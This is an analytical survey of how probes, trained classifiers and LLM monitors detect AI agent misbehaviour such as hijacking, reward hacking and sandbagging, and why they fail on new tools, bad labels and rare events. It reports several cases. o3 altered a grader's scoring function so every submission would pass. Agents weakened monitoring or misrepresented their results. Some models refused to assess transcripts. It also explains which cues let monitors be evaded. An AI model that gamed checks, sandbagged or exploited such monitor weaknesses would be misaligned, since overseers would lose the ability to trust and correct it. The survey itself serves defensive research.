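A probe needs labelled examples, and real examples of an agent misbehaving are rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a few bad examples may be enough if normal ones are plentiful. But the task was to detect spam, and the researchers acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for current models and that success in detecting it does not guarantee success with unfamiliar, complex misbehaviour. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages, and their probe was still improving as they added more.

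Prompting can make up for some missing training examples. In *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, researchers at OpenAI asked a model directly about the property they wanted to detect and combined this with a probe. The combination beat either method alone and needed little data, but it required extra inference, which reduces the compute savings from using a probe.

Even with enough examples, a probe can learn to detect something that merely accompanies the misbehaviour. In the two-number example, suppose the second number measures how much a run discusses tests. The hacking runs discussed them more, so the probe gives that number some weight. An honest run at (3, 6), which has a low first number but discusses tests a lot, would score 24 and trigger an alarm. Anthropic's probe may have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more harmless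 scientific requests than their separate classifiers did, which suggests that it responds partly to the subject matter.

How researchers produce their examples can also introduce a correlate. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trained one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then compared their activations. A detector could succeed by identifying which copy the activations came from. The researchers partly addressed this by testing the detector on models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Even so, a detector that relies on differences between the copies may fail on a commercial model that occasionally cheats, because that model has no separate copy trained to hack.

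### Who can read the internals

A probe works only with the model it was fitted to. Reflection AI's probe reads 5,120 values per token from one layer of Beam. Another model may have a different number of values per token, and the value in a given position would mean something else. A company that switches models can keep its labelled traces, but it has to run them through the new model, fit a new probe and choose a new threshold. Updates to the same model can also make a probe out of date. A monitor that reads text can stay the same, but its accuracy needs to be checked again.

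The larger obstacle is access to the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues expect MindGuard's users to be companies that serve their own models and organisations that run open-weight ones. Customers of closed models can use a probe only if the developer runs it for them, and they would then depend on the developer's choice of what to look for. For example, a developer worried about weapons may not have a probe that detects an agent editing tests.

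*Undercurrent* (2026) describes an open-source tool for organisations that run their own models. Servers process many users' requests together, so the tool tracks which activations belong to each request and sends them to the right probe. A probe can stop the model mid-answer or just record its scores. The tool does not include trained probes, so organisations have to supply their own.

A customer of a closed model could also run the agent's trace through an open-weight model and probe that model's activations. Alfano and colleagues did something similar when they trained their probe, since some of their traces came from models other than Beam. But the customer would have to pay for a second model to process the whole trace. The activations would also reflect how the second model represents the text, so they could not reveal anything the agent's own model computed but did not write down.

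## Whether labelled examples prepare a detector for new tools and tasks

Companies eventually give their agents new tools and tasks, and researchers disagree about how much the old labelled examples then help trained detectors and probes. The case for training rests on scores such as DriftNet's F1 of 98.3% on unfamiliar tasks, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain credit to reading the steps in sequence. Critics reply that a detector can score this well by learning patterns that come from how researchers built the dataset, such as which tools or phrases happen to accompany attacks. Those patterns would be useless on another company's runs.

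Much depends on what the test runs have in common with the training runs.

### Tasks shared between training and testing

Zavrak measured the effect of unseen tasks by splitting RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks, in two ways. The random split puts runs of the same task in both the training and test data, while the task-disjoint split keeps every test task out of training. A graph network given only tool names, result lengths and argument fingerprints had an AUROC of 0.898 on the random split and 0.640 on the task-disjoint split. When the network was given the text of arguments and results instead, its AUROC was 0.992 on the random split and 0.891 on the task-disjoint split.

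Zavrak attributes the inflation to memorisation. Each task uses its own few tools, so a classifier can learn what runs of that task look like. For example, if the agent reads the same file in every normal run of a sales report task, the fingerprint of the file's path is always the same number, say 4,127. A classifier can learn that read_file with 4,127 means a normal run, and with a random split the same combination appears again in the test. The file in an unfamiliar task has a different, arbitrary fingerprint, so this association doesn't help there. Text carries over better because similar arguments have similar embeddings, but the random split still inflated the text-based classifier's score by ten points.

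A rule that uses only a tool's name can do well on a benchmark when the test domains also appear in the training data. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested a rule that records whether most training calls to each tool were unsafe, then gives every later call to that tool the same verdict. On 1,220 steps derived from AgentDojo, its F1 was 90.1% when the training and test steps came from the same domains. It fell to 49.5% when the researchers held out a whole domain, such as banking. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain, and for the rest the rule defaulted to the most common label. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of understanding, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that the result doesn't prove any real detector works this way.

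Testing a detector on unseen tasks does not show whether it can handle new tools if the tools stay the same. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same set of 20 to 23 tools. When Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on tool counts alone, it scored 0.788 on unseen AgentDrift tasks and 0.777 on familiar ones. DriftNet scored 98.3% on the same task-disjoint split, so that result does not measure how well it handles new tools.

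A stricter approach is to hold out an entire source of data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for probes that recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset, though a gap remained among datasets that mixed the two. The AUROC of 0.912 on an unfamiliar dataset suggests that the probes learned something general along with these shortcuts. The study tested prompts, not agent runs.

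### The study by Abbasi and colleagues

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues published the broadest test of these problems on agent traces. They began by auditing eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, DriftNet, Skynet, TrajAD and Zavrak's detector. Six included no test on a second benchmark or source. The other five included only a partial one, for example with faulty runs from elsewhere but no normal runs. None used a test in which every tool was absent from the training data. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

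The researchers then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift supplied artificial runs from five domains (email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine), which had 103 tools in total and shared none of them. AgentDojo supplied 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 normal runs, all recorded from five real models. The researchers separately scored another 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the attack failed.

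They trained five detectors. The behavioural model is a logistic regression on ten features of a run that do not identify specific tools, such as its length and the variety of tools used. The combined model adds how often the agent called each tool. The sequence model is a small recurrent network that takes the tool names in order, along with the ten behavioural features. The other two, a reimplementation of DriftNet and a classifier based on word frequencies, use the text of the run. For comparison, the researchers ran AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor prompt, which needed no training on either benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

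To measure how unfamiliar a test is, the researchers define tool coverage as

κ = (test calls to tools that appear in the normal training runs) / (all test calls).

Suppose the normal training runs use only read_file and send_email. In one test run, the agent calls read_file and send_email, and in another it calls read_file, create_invoice and post_message. Three of the five calls go to familiar tools, so coverage (κ) is 60%. A new tool lowers coverage more if the agent uses it often.

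### When the tools are new

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test runs and left everything else unchanged. The table gives each model's AUROC.

| Tool coverage | Behavioural model | Combined model | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 | – |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

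When every tool was familiar, the sequence model performed best and the behavioural model worst, and the order reversed when none were. A developer who chose a detector by its score on familiar tools would therefore choose the one that performs worst on new ones. The two models switched places somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so a company that replaced about half of its agent's tools could lose the benefit of the more elaborate sequence model.

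This happens mostly because new tools produce inputs that were not in the models' training data. The sequence model represents each tool by a list of learned numbers, with one extra list for unknown tools. No training run contained an unknown tool, so training never gave that list useful values, but the model uses it for every new tool in the test.

In the combined model, a run with only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool. Its score becomes

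g = w_B · z_B + (w_A · c + b),

where z_B holds the behavioural facts, w_B and w_A are the weights for behaviour and tools, c is the constant list that the zero counts turn into, and b is a fixed offset. The part in brackets is the same for all such runs, so it can't help to rank them. The behavioural weights have to do that alone, and they rank the runs worse than the behavioural model's weights do because the model learned them jointly with the tool counts. The constant also causes false alarms. When the researchers held out a domain, w_A · c was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven for every run. In the test with hidden names, the combined model's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% at full coverage to 65.7% at zero, and the sequence model's rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

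Dropout during training corrects much of this. For the sequence model, the researchers replaced a random 20% of the tool names in training with the unknown entry, so the model learned to work without them. This raised its AUROC at zero coverage from 0.674 to 0.794 and kept its false-positive rate at or below 7%, with no loss on familiar tools. When the combined model was also trained on a copy of the data with all tool counts set to zero, it performed almost the same as the behavioural model.

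However, dropout cannot help a model learn about a tool that is missing from the training data. In another test, the researchers left out one domain at a time, along with all its tools. The ordinary sequence model scored between 0.639 and 0.736 on the missing domain. Dropout raised this to between 0.747 and 0.870, still slightly below the simple behavioural model in all five domains.

Detectors that read text performed better, since an unfamiliar tool name still has a meaning. The DriftNet reimplementation scored at least 0.904 on every domain missing from its training data. But its alarm threshold, set to catch 80% of attacked runs in the training data, caught only 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email.

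AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains have no tools in common. When the researchers held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined model did not consistently perform worse than the behavioural one. The crossing point near 50% will probably differ for other agents, but any detector that learns a separate value for each tool can have the problem of untrained inputs.

### From one benchmark to another

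The transfer test changed the whole benchmark at once. Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where tool coverage was 7.5%. To check whether each detector could learn AgentDojo at all, they also trained it on some AgentDojo tasks and tested it on others. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
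|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| DriftNet reimplementation | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift it scored 0.856 and 0.817, well below the two trained detectors that read text. A company that compared the detectors on AgentDrift alone would have rejected the only one that also worked on AgentDojo.

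The word-frequency classifier shows how a detector can be nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark but useless when tested on a different one. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of normal runs but fewer than 5% of attacked ones, because the model that wrote the runs followed a different template for each category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run, so searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the search mostly detects attempted injections, whether or not the agent obeyed.

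Pinjari and Saint-Germain had documented similar patterns when they released AgentDrift. Nearly 29% of its planted instructions name an address at the same fictional domain, and three quarters of the harmless but suspicious-looking runs mention $5,000. The planted instruction also arrives at the second or third step in about 98% of the hijacked runs, so DriftNet may locate it partly by its position. They were most worried that the names of fictional users and companies reveal many of the labels. But when Abbasi and colleagues removed the names, enough other clues remained that the word-frequency classifier's AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

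An attacker can influence some of the cues that detectors learn. Altering one such cue in the attacked AgentDrift runs cut the combined model's recall from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not test whether attacks altered this way would still succeed against an agent.

AlignmentCheck's score of 0.930 may be too high, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. The monitor also relies on what tool names mean. Its AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765 when every name was hidden, so it might struggle with a company's cryptically named internal tools. A plausible reason for its success is that it judges whether each action serves the user's request, which is the same question in every benchmark, but the study cannot prove this.

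The study also cannot show why the trained detectors failed, because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels. The researchers tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, and AgentDojo has few normal runs. TrajAD, however, detected faults in an unfamiliar domain almost as well as in familiar ones, though the same procedure had created the faults in both. *TRACE* (2026) presents a way of training models to judge long runs and compares it with ordinary fine-tuning. A judge fine-tuned on the ASSEBench dataset did well on R-Judge, which has similar runs, but much worse on Pre-Ex-Bench. One fine-tuned on Pre-Ex-Bench gave nearly the same verdict for every ASSEBench run. The paper's own method transferred better in both directions. Transfer thus seems to depend on how closely the new runs resemble the old ones and on how researchers train the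 detector, so a score on one benchmark is not enough to predict it.

### Labels that miss what the agent did

All these comparisons depend on the labels being right. Adeniji and colleagues tested automatic labels using the calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Their label for verification missed silent overrides, in which the agent corrected a result without repeating the calculation.

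Such silent overrides accounted for 10% of the corrupted results with nemotron-3-ultra, 57% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% with Mistral Large 3, counting only results whose later use the researchers could determine. These rates are approximate because the automatic flag for silent overrides missed some cases and wrongly included others.

The verification label also had false positives. It matched a human reviewer's judgement on 67 of 81 runs, but most of those runs contained no verification, so high agreement was easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the label marked a repeated calculation as a check when the agent was, for example, stuck in a loop. A detector trained on these labels would probably rate agents as careful when they were looping and as careless when they quietly corrected their errors. It would still score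 well on any test that used the same labels.

Two human annotators who worked without seeing the automatic labels also agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.29, so their labels did not provide a clear standard either. "Verified" may need a more precise definition before anyone can train a detector to recognise it.

The behaviour associated with a label can also change with the task. On arithmetic problems, three of the models repeated 41% to 70% of the corrupted calculations. On chemistry problems with the same calculator, where the models could not easily work out the answer themselves, none of them repeated any. The researchers corrupted the results somewhat differently for the two tasks, so the size of the change is uncertain. But a detector that learned from the arithmetic runs that careful agents repeat their calculations would not identify any careful agents in the chemistry runs.

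Using a language model to label runs can introduce a different error. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that wrote AgentDrift review its own work, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless but suspicious-looking runs, classing many of them as malicious. The researchers disregarded its verdicts and checked 1,200 runs by hand, finding 99.6% correctly labelled. Some errors still affected DriftNet's results. In nine of the 12 hijacked runs that DriftNet missed, the step marked as the entry point contained no readable instruction, so DriftNet had little to detect.

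AgentDojo's labels have a more basic ambiguity. Some of its attacks try only to stop the agent from finishing its task, and the benchmark labels these runs hijacked whenever the task remains unfinished, even if the agent failed for an unrelated reason. This affects up to 101 of the 2,294 runs labelled hijacked.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would involve training a detector on some sources and trying it on another that contains both normal and misbehaving runs, so that it could not succeed just by telling two collections apart. Abbasi and colleagues recommend always reporting tool coverage and including a test with many new tools. The developers should set the alarm threshold before the test. They should also train the same detector on the new source to see whether a poor result comes from failed transfer or a weak design. A simple baseline, such as a word count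 or a list of tools, would show how much of the score can be achieved without understanding.

The test should also include pairs of runs that differ only in the misbehaviour. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) built a probe for an agent that works from screenshots. The probe separated steps with a malicious banner from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.998, but it could not reliably tell the malicious banner from one with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and colours. It may therefore have been detecting banners in general. With only 20 test runs, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

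Monitors that need no training require similar checks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 64 proposed calls with different wording around them. Replacing the tool names with meaningless ones raised the share it blocked by 11.5 percentage points, and rewording the tag around untrusted text lowered it by 8.3 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe call, so the changes affected only false alarms. The edits barely affected GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect therefore depends on the model and prompt, and a company would have to repeat the check whenever it changed either.

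Pinjari and Saint-Germain regard logged traffic from real agents as the decisive test for DriftNet, which has not yet been tested this way. A company could run a small version of this test on its own agents by having people label a sample of recent runs without seeing the detector's output. The sample should include runs that use tools added after the detector was trained, and reviewers should be able to mark a run as undecidable when the trace contains too little evidence.

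## False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

A company that labels a sample of its agents' recent runs will probably find few bad ones. Bad runs are much more common in published tests. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or faults made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both good and bad runs. None of the evaluations varied that share. A detector that does well on such a test can still raise mostly false alarms in practice, because nearly every run it checks is acceptable.

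### From recall to precision

Write π for the prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of N runs, πN misbehave, and the detector correctly flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N runs are acceptable, and it wrongly flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels N and leaves

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Abbasi and colleagues apply this formula to their detectors, including the combined model, a logistic regression that uses a run's behaviour and its tool counts. On AgentDrift, this model had a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. If 20 of 1,000 runs are hijacked (a prevalence of 2%), the model flags about 15 of them (0.771 × 20) and about 188 of the acceptable runs (0.192 × 980), so its precision is 7.6%. Reviewers would open about 12 acceptable runs for every hijacked one, and the model would miss about five hijacked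 runs.

The same model looks much better in a balanced test. The table applies the formula to its recall and false-positive rate.

| Prevalence | Correct alerts per 1,000 runs | False alerts per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 80% |
| 10% | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.4% |

The model's AUROC is 0.879 in every row because AUROC does not depend on how common bad runs are. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 acceptable runs for every hijacked one. An alert multiplies the odds of a hijack by R/F, which is about 4 for this model, so it raises them only from 1:49 to about 1:12.

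For half the alerts to be correct, πR must equal (1 − π)F. With the same recall and prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to be

F = 0.02 × 0.771 / 0.98 ≈ 1.6%,

about a twelfth of the actual rate. A company could get there by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then catch fewer of the hijacked runs.

Accepting lower recall to get fewer false alarms can be worthwhile. The sequence model's recall was 68.2%, lower than the combined model's, but its false-positive rate was only 4.5%. Per 1,000 runs, it would find about two fewer hijacked runs than the combined model and raise 144 fewer false alarms, for a precision of 24%. The trained detectors that read text had almost no false alarms, but much of this was due to the templates in AgentDrift's artificial runs.

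A detector's published precision can be high almost entirely because failures are common in the test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed runs, but warns that 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. The main threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs. If only 2% of runs failed, a detector with that false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 17%, even if it caught every failure.

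The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle. When misbehaviour is rare, the number of alerts depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, so a company can set the threshold using acceptable runs alone. It would still need examples of misbehaviour to measure how much the detector misses at that threshold.

### How rare is misbehaviour?

Abbasi and colleagues expect hijacked runs to be a small but unknown share of the runs a company audits. They calculated precision for shares of 1% to 10%, and the size of their test sets determined the lower end. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) estimated how often coding agents misbehave without an attacker, using a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. In SWE-chat, a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case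 of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission. In 1.8%, the agent seriously misrepresented how successful its work had been. The corresponding rates in Transluce's own coding sessions were 0.0% and 0.1%.

A prevalence of 2% is therefore realistic for some agents and kinds of misbehaviour, but could be twenty times too high for others. If the prevalence were 0.1%, only one in 250 of the combined model's alerts would be correct.

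### Some acceptable runs cause more false alarms

The false-positive rate is an average over all acceptable runs, and a detector can be much worse on some kinds than on others. The combined model flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's normal runs but 38.7% of its "hard negatives", which are legitimate runs that look suspicious. Hard negatives were 27% of the acceptable runs but caused more than half of the false alarms.

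At 2% prevalence, with the same detector, threshold and number of attacks, precision would be 11.7% if all the acceptable runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives (acceptable runs that look suspicious). An agent that handles security warnings or large payments will produce more suspicious-looking runs than one that summarises reports, so a company can't assume that another company's false-positive rate will apply to its own agents.

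Failed attacks also make false alarms harder to count. The combined model flagged 21.8% of the runs in which the agent resisted a planted instruction. These alerts are false if the aim is to find hijacked runs, but a security team may still want to know about the attempted attacks.

### AlignmentCheck's alerts

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor prompt, on AgentDojo runs with two models. It ranked the runs well with both, but its alerts were much less reliable. The table gives the results of the monitor's own decision rule, which flags a run if the model flags any step, and the precision they imply at 2% prevalence.

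| Benchmark | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, the two models caught almost the same share of hijacked runs, but Llama would raise about 170 false alarms per 1,000 runs and Claude about 37. On AgentDrift, however, Claude raised more false alarms than Llama. A company would have to measure each model's false alarm rate on its own agents before choosing between the two models.

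Claude's precision on AgentDojo is also uncertain, because the false-positive rate of 3.8% comes from about 15 false alarms in only 392 normal runs. The 95% interval for precision is 0.203 to 0.591. Claude sometimes refused to answer, and the software counts a refusal as an alarm. Leaving out the refusals lowers the false-positive rate to 2.8%.

Meta reports a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% for AlignmentCheck. At the same prevalence, these figures would give a precision of about 40%, so most alerts would still be false.

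### Errors accumulate over a run

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of an acceptable run has a false-positive rate of p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, an acceptable 500-step run has a 39% chance of being flagged, since the chance of no false alarm is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The table gives the share of acceptable runs flagged at other rates and lengths.

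| False-positive rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 39.4% |

To flag only 1% of acceptable 500-step runs, the monitor could afford about one false alarm in 50,000 steps.

Independence is an approximation, because the steps of a run have a lot in common. For example, if an agent is working on security software, a monitor that mistakes one step for an attack will probably misread others too. The false alarms then fall in fewer runs than the formula predicts. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the share of acceptable runs flagged can lie anywhere between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). For 500 steps at 0.1%, that range is 0.1% to 50%. The low end applies if the same few runs trigger an alarm at every step, and the high end if no run triggers more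 than one.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how false alarms accumulate over a run. In the experiment, one agent holds a secret, such as a login token, and another presses for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's calls, an activation probe predicts whether that call will leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in harmless control runs. Runs in which the agent never leaked the secret had a median of 23 calls, so about 69% of them would have had at least one false alarm if errors were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because the false alarms clustered in the same runs.

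Clustering helped, but not nearly enough for a system that stops an agent at the first alarm. The probe did well on individual calls. In the test with Qwen3-32B, it caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its alerts were correct although only about 2% of the calls leaked anything. But when Raghav raised the threshold so that about 5% of the runs without a leak triggered an alarm, the probe caught only 26% of the runs with a leak. Even this result is optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test runs. With a threshold chosen on the training runs, the probe raised an alarm in 29% of the test runs without a leak.

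A company can avoid the independence assumption by setting its false-alarm limit for whole runs. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a method for agents whose steps are scored by a separate model. After each step, the method updates a running measure of the evidence that the run will fail, and it raises an alarm if this measure crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold to limit the share of successful runs that ever trigger an alarm, even when the scores depend on one another.

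However, strict limits on false alarms require many acceptable runs. Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 such runs, all independent, to be 95% confident that its threshold will keep false alarms at or below 5%. By the same formula, a 0.1% limit requires nearly 3,000. Extra steps from the same run do not count towards the total. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

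### MALT and the 2026 pilot

In October 2025, METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts for testing monitors like the ones it uses in its own evaluations. The transcripts show agents running on 21 models and working on software and research tasks. In 103 of the runs, an agent hacked its task's reward unprompted. METR found no natural examples of deliberate sabotage, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then had another model remove mentions of this instruction from the reasoning. MALT contains 1,505 of these and similar prompted runs.

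Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 runs were benign. Another 8,229 were not reviewed and are presumed benign, though METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A monitor tested on the unreviewed runs could appear to have a false-positive rate above 5% just by detecting misbehaviour in runs wrongly labelled benign. METR therefore tested its monitors only on reviewed runs.

The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR chose this rate because its researchers could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 runs a day would have nearly 5,000 false alarms to review.

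*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) reports a pilot that repeated METR's tests. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have overcome the refusals, but they kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged so that the results would be comparable.

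At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one run that every auditor flagged, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and altered the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

Newer models therefore seem to have improved detection of reward hacking more than detection of sandbagging. One likely reason is that reward hacking leaves evidence in the agent's code, while sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning or not at all. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Real sandbagging could also be much subtler than MALT's examples, in which the agent often states its plan openly.

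These are good results, but if 2% of runs contained misbehaviour, most alerts would still be false. With 80% recall, an auditor would correctly flag 16 of 1,000 runs and wrongly flag 49, for a precision of about 25%. Perfect recall would raise this only to 29%. MALT can't be used to estimate precision in practice, because METR selected many of the dataset's runs for suspicious signs. METR warns that the frequency of the labels is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is.

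Hall and Thompson added a second dataset to get closer to ordinary use. It contains only risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild", whereas MALT's agents were working on test tasks. They conclude that the auditors they tested do not seem suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, because false alarms increase as an auditor catches more misbehaviour. However, they consider these auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

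### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

An auditor can be more useful for estimating prevalence because a company can correct an average for known errors without finding out which verdicts were wrong. If A is the share of runs the auditor flags, then A = πR + (1 − π)F. Solving for prevalence gives

π = (A − F) / (R − F).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models used as judges. Suppose an auditor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and flags 6.5% of runs. The estimated prevalence is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%. This estimate is right even though three quarters of the alerts are false.

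The correction requires an accurate false-positive rate, especially when misbehaviour is rare. If the true false-positive rate in this example were 4%, the prevalence would be 3.3%, and if it were 6%, the prevalence would be only 0.7%. To measure a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, a company would need roughly 1,800 acceptable runs with reliable labels. Hall and Thompson's optimism about estimating prevalence therefore depends on extensive human labelling of runs that are typical of the company's own.

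Low recall can also make misbehaviour look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions. The judge found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true prevalence from a flag rate of zero. For a judge that reports defects in 10% of cases, the paper gives a rough, illustrative estimate of 29% to 56% for the true prevalence.

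The same caution applies to the 0.0% rate in Transluce's own sessions. Zhang refined the judge to avoid false positives in severe cases, which makes the cases it flags more credible but may also have made it miss others.

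## The cost of checking and how deployed systems divide the work

A capable model that reads everything an agent does can detect harm that no rule anticipates, but each call costs money, and a check before an action also makes the user wait. Fixed rules, small classifiers and probes cost very little per run, but they often can't determine whether an ordinary-looking payment is the one the user wanted. Developers therefore have to decide how much of an agent's work the capable model should read.

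### What one check costs

A study by She and colleagues measured the cost of checking an agent's action with ProvenanceGuard, which makes an average of 3.6 inference calls per case, and with two simpler methods that make one call each. The costs are averages over four commercial models.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1,303 | 377 | $0.003 |
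| Single provenance prompt | 1,657 | 1,212 | $0.006 |
| ProvenanceGuard | 3,979 | 1,761 | $0.011 |

Checking a million actions a day would cost a company about $3,000 a day with the plain prompt and about $11,000 with ProvenanceGuard. The cost depends mostly on how much the model writes, because developers charge more for output than for input.

Using a cheaper model can offset the cost of the extra calls. ProvenanceGuard with GPT-5 Mini cost less than the plain prompt with GPT-5. It missed 1.2% of the misaligned traces on one benchmark, compared with 27.3% for the plain prompt, and the two were nearly equal on the other benchmark.

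The delay may matter more than the price. ProvenanceGuard took an average of 2.9 seconds per case with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, including network delay, and 7.5 seconds with Qwen 3.5 9B on the researchers' own hardware. At those speeds, checking ten of an agent's actions would add 29 to 75 seconds. That is tolerable for a task that runs overnight but irritating for someone waiting for a reply.

Both costs are small compared with the cost of interrupting a person. If answering an unnecessary question takes one minute of a worker's time at $30 an hour, each interruption costs 50 cents, or about as much as 45 ProvenanceGuard checks. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0% of successful runs, while the plain prompt interrupted 31.2%. At that rate, ProvenanceGuard would save about nine cents in interruptions per successful run, far more than the additional 0.8 cents for its check. A more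 expensive detector can therefore be cheaper overall if it raises fewer false alarms.

*Agent-Sentry* reduces the delay by calling a language model only when its two faster layers can't decide. With decision trees in the first layer, these two layers together add less than 10 milliseconds to a run. Each call to the language model takes 1.2 seconds, and an average run includes two actions that need a decision, so using the model every time would add 2.4 seconds. *Agent-Sentry* sends it only 3.1% of decisions, which reduces the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run.

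That average combines many actions that pass almost instantly with a few that wait the full 1.2 seconds. It also depends on the agent's job, since the travel agent needed the language model for 1.5% of decisions and the shopping agent needed it for 15%. The overall share of decisions that needed the model rose to 31% when hand-written checks replaced the decision trees.

Developers have mostly published how much computing power probes use, which is a small fraction of what a separate monitor uses. Those figures leave out the work of labelling examples and refitting the probe for each new model.

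### A cheap filter and an expensive reader

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 200 involve misbehaviour. A cheap filter costs $0.001 per run, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. A strong model that reads the whole trace costs $0.50 per run, with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The company can have the strong model read every run or only those the filter flags.

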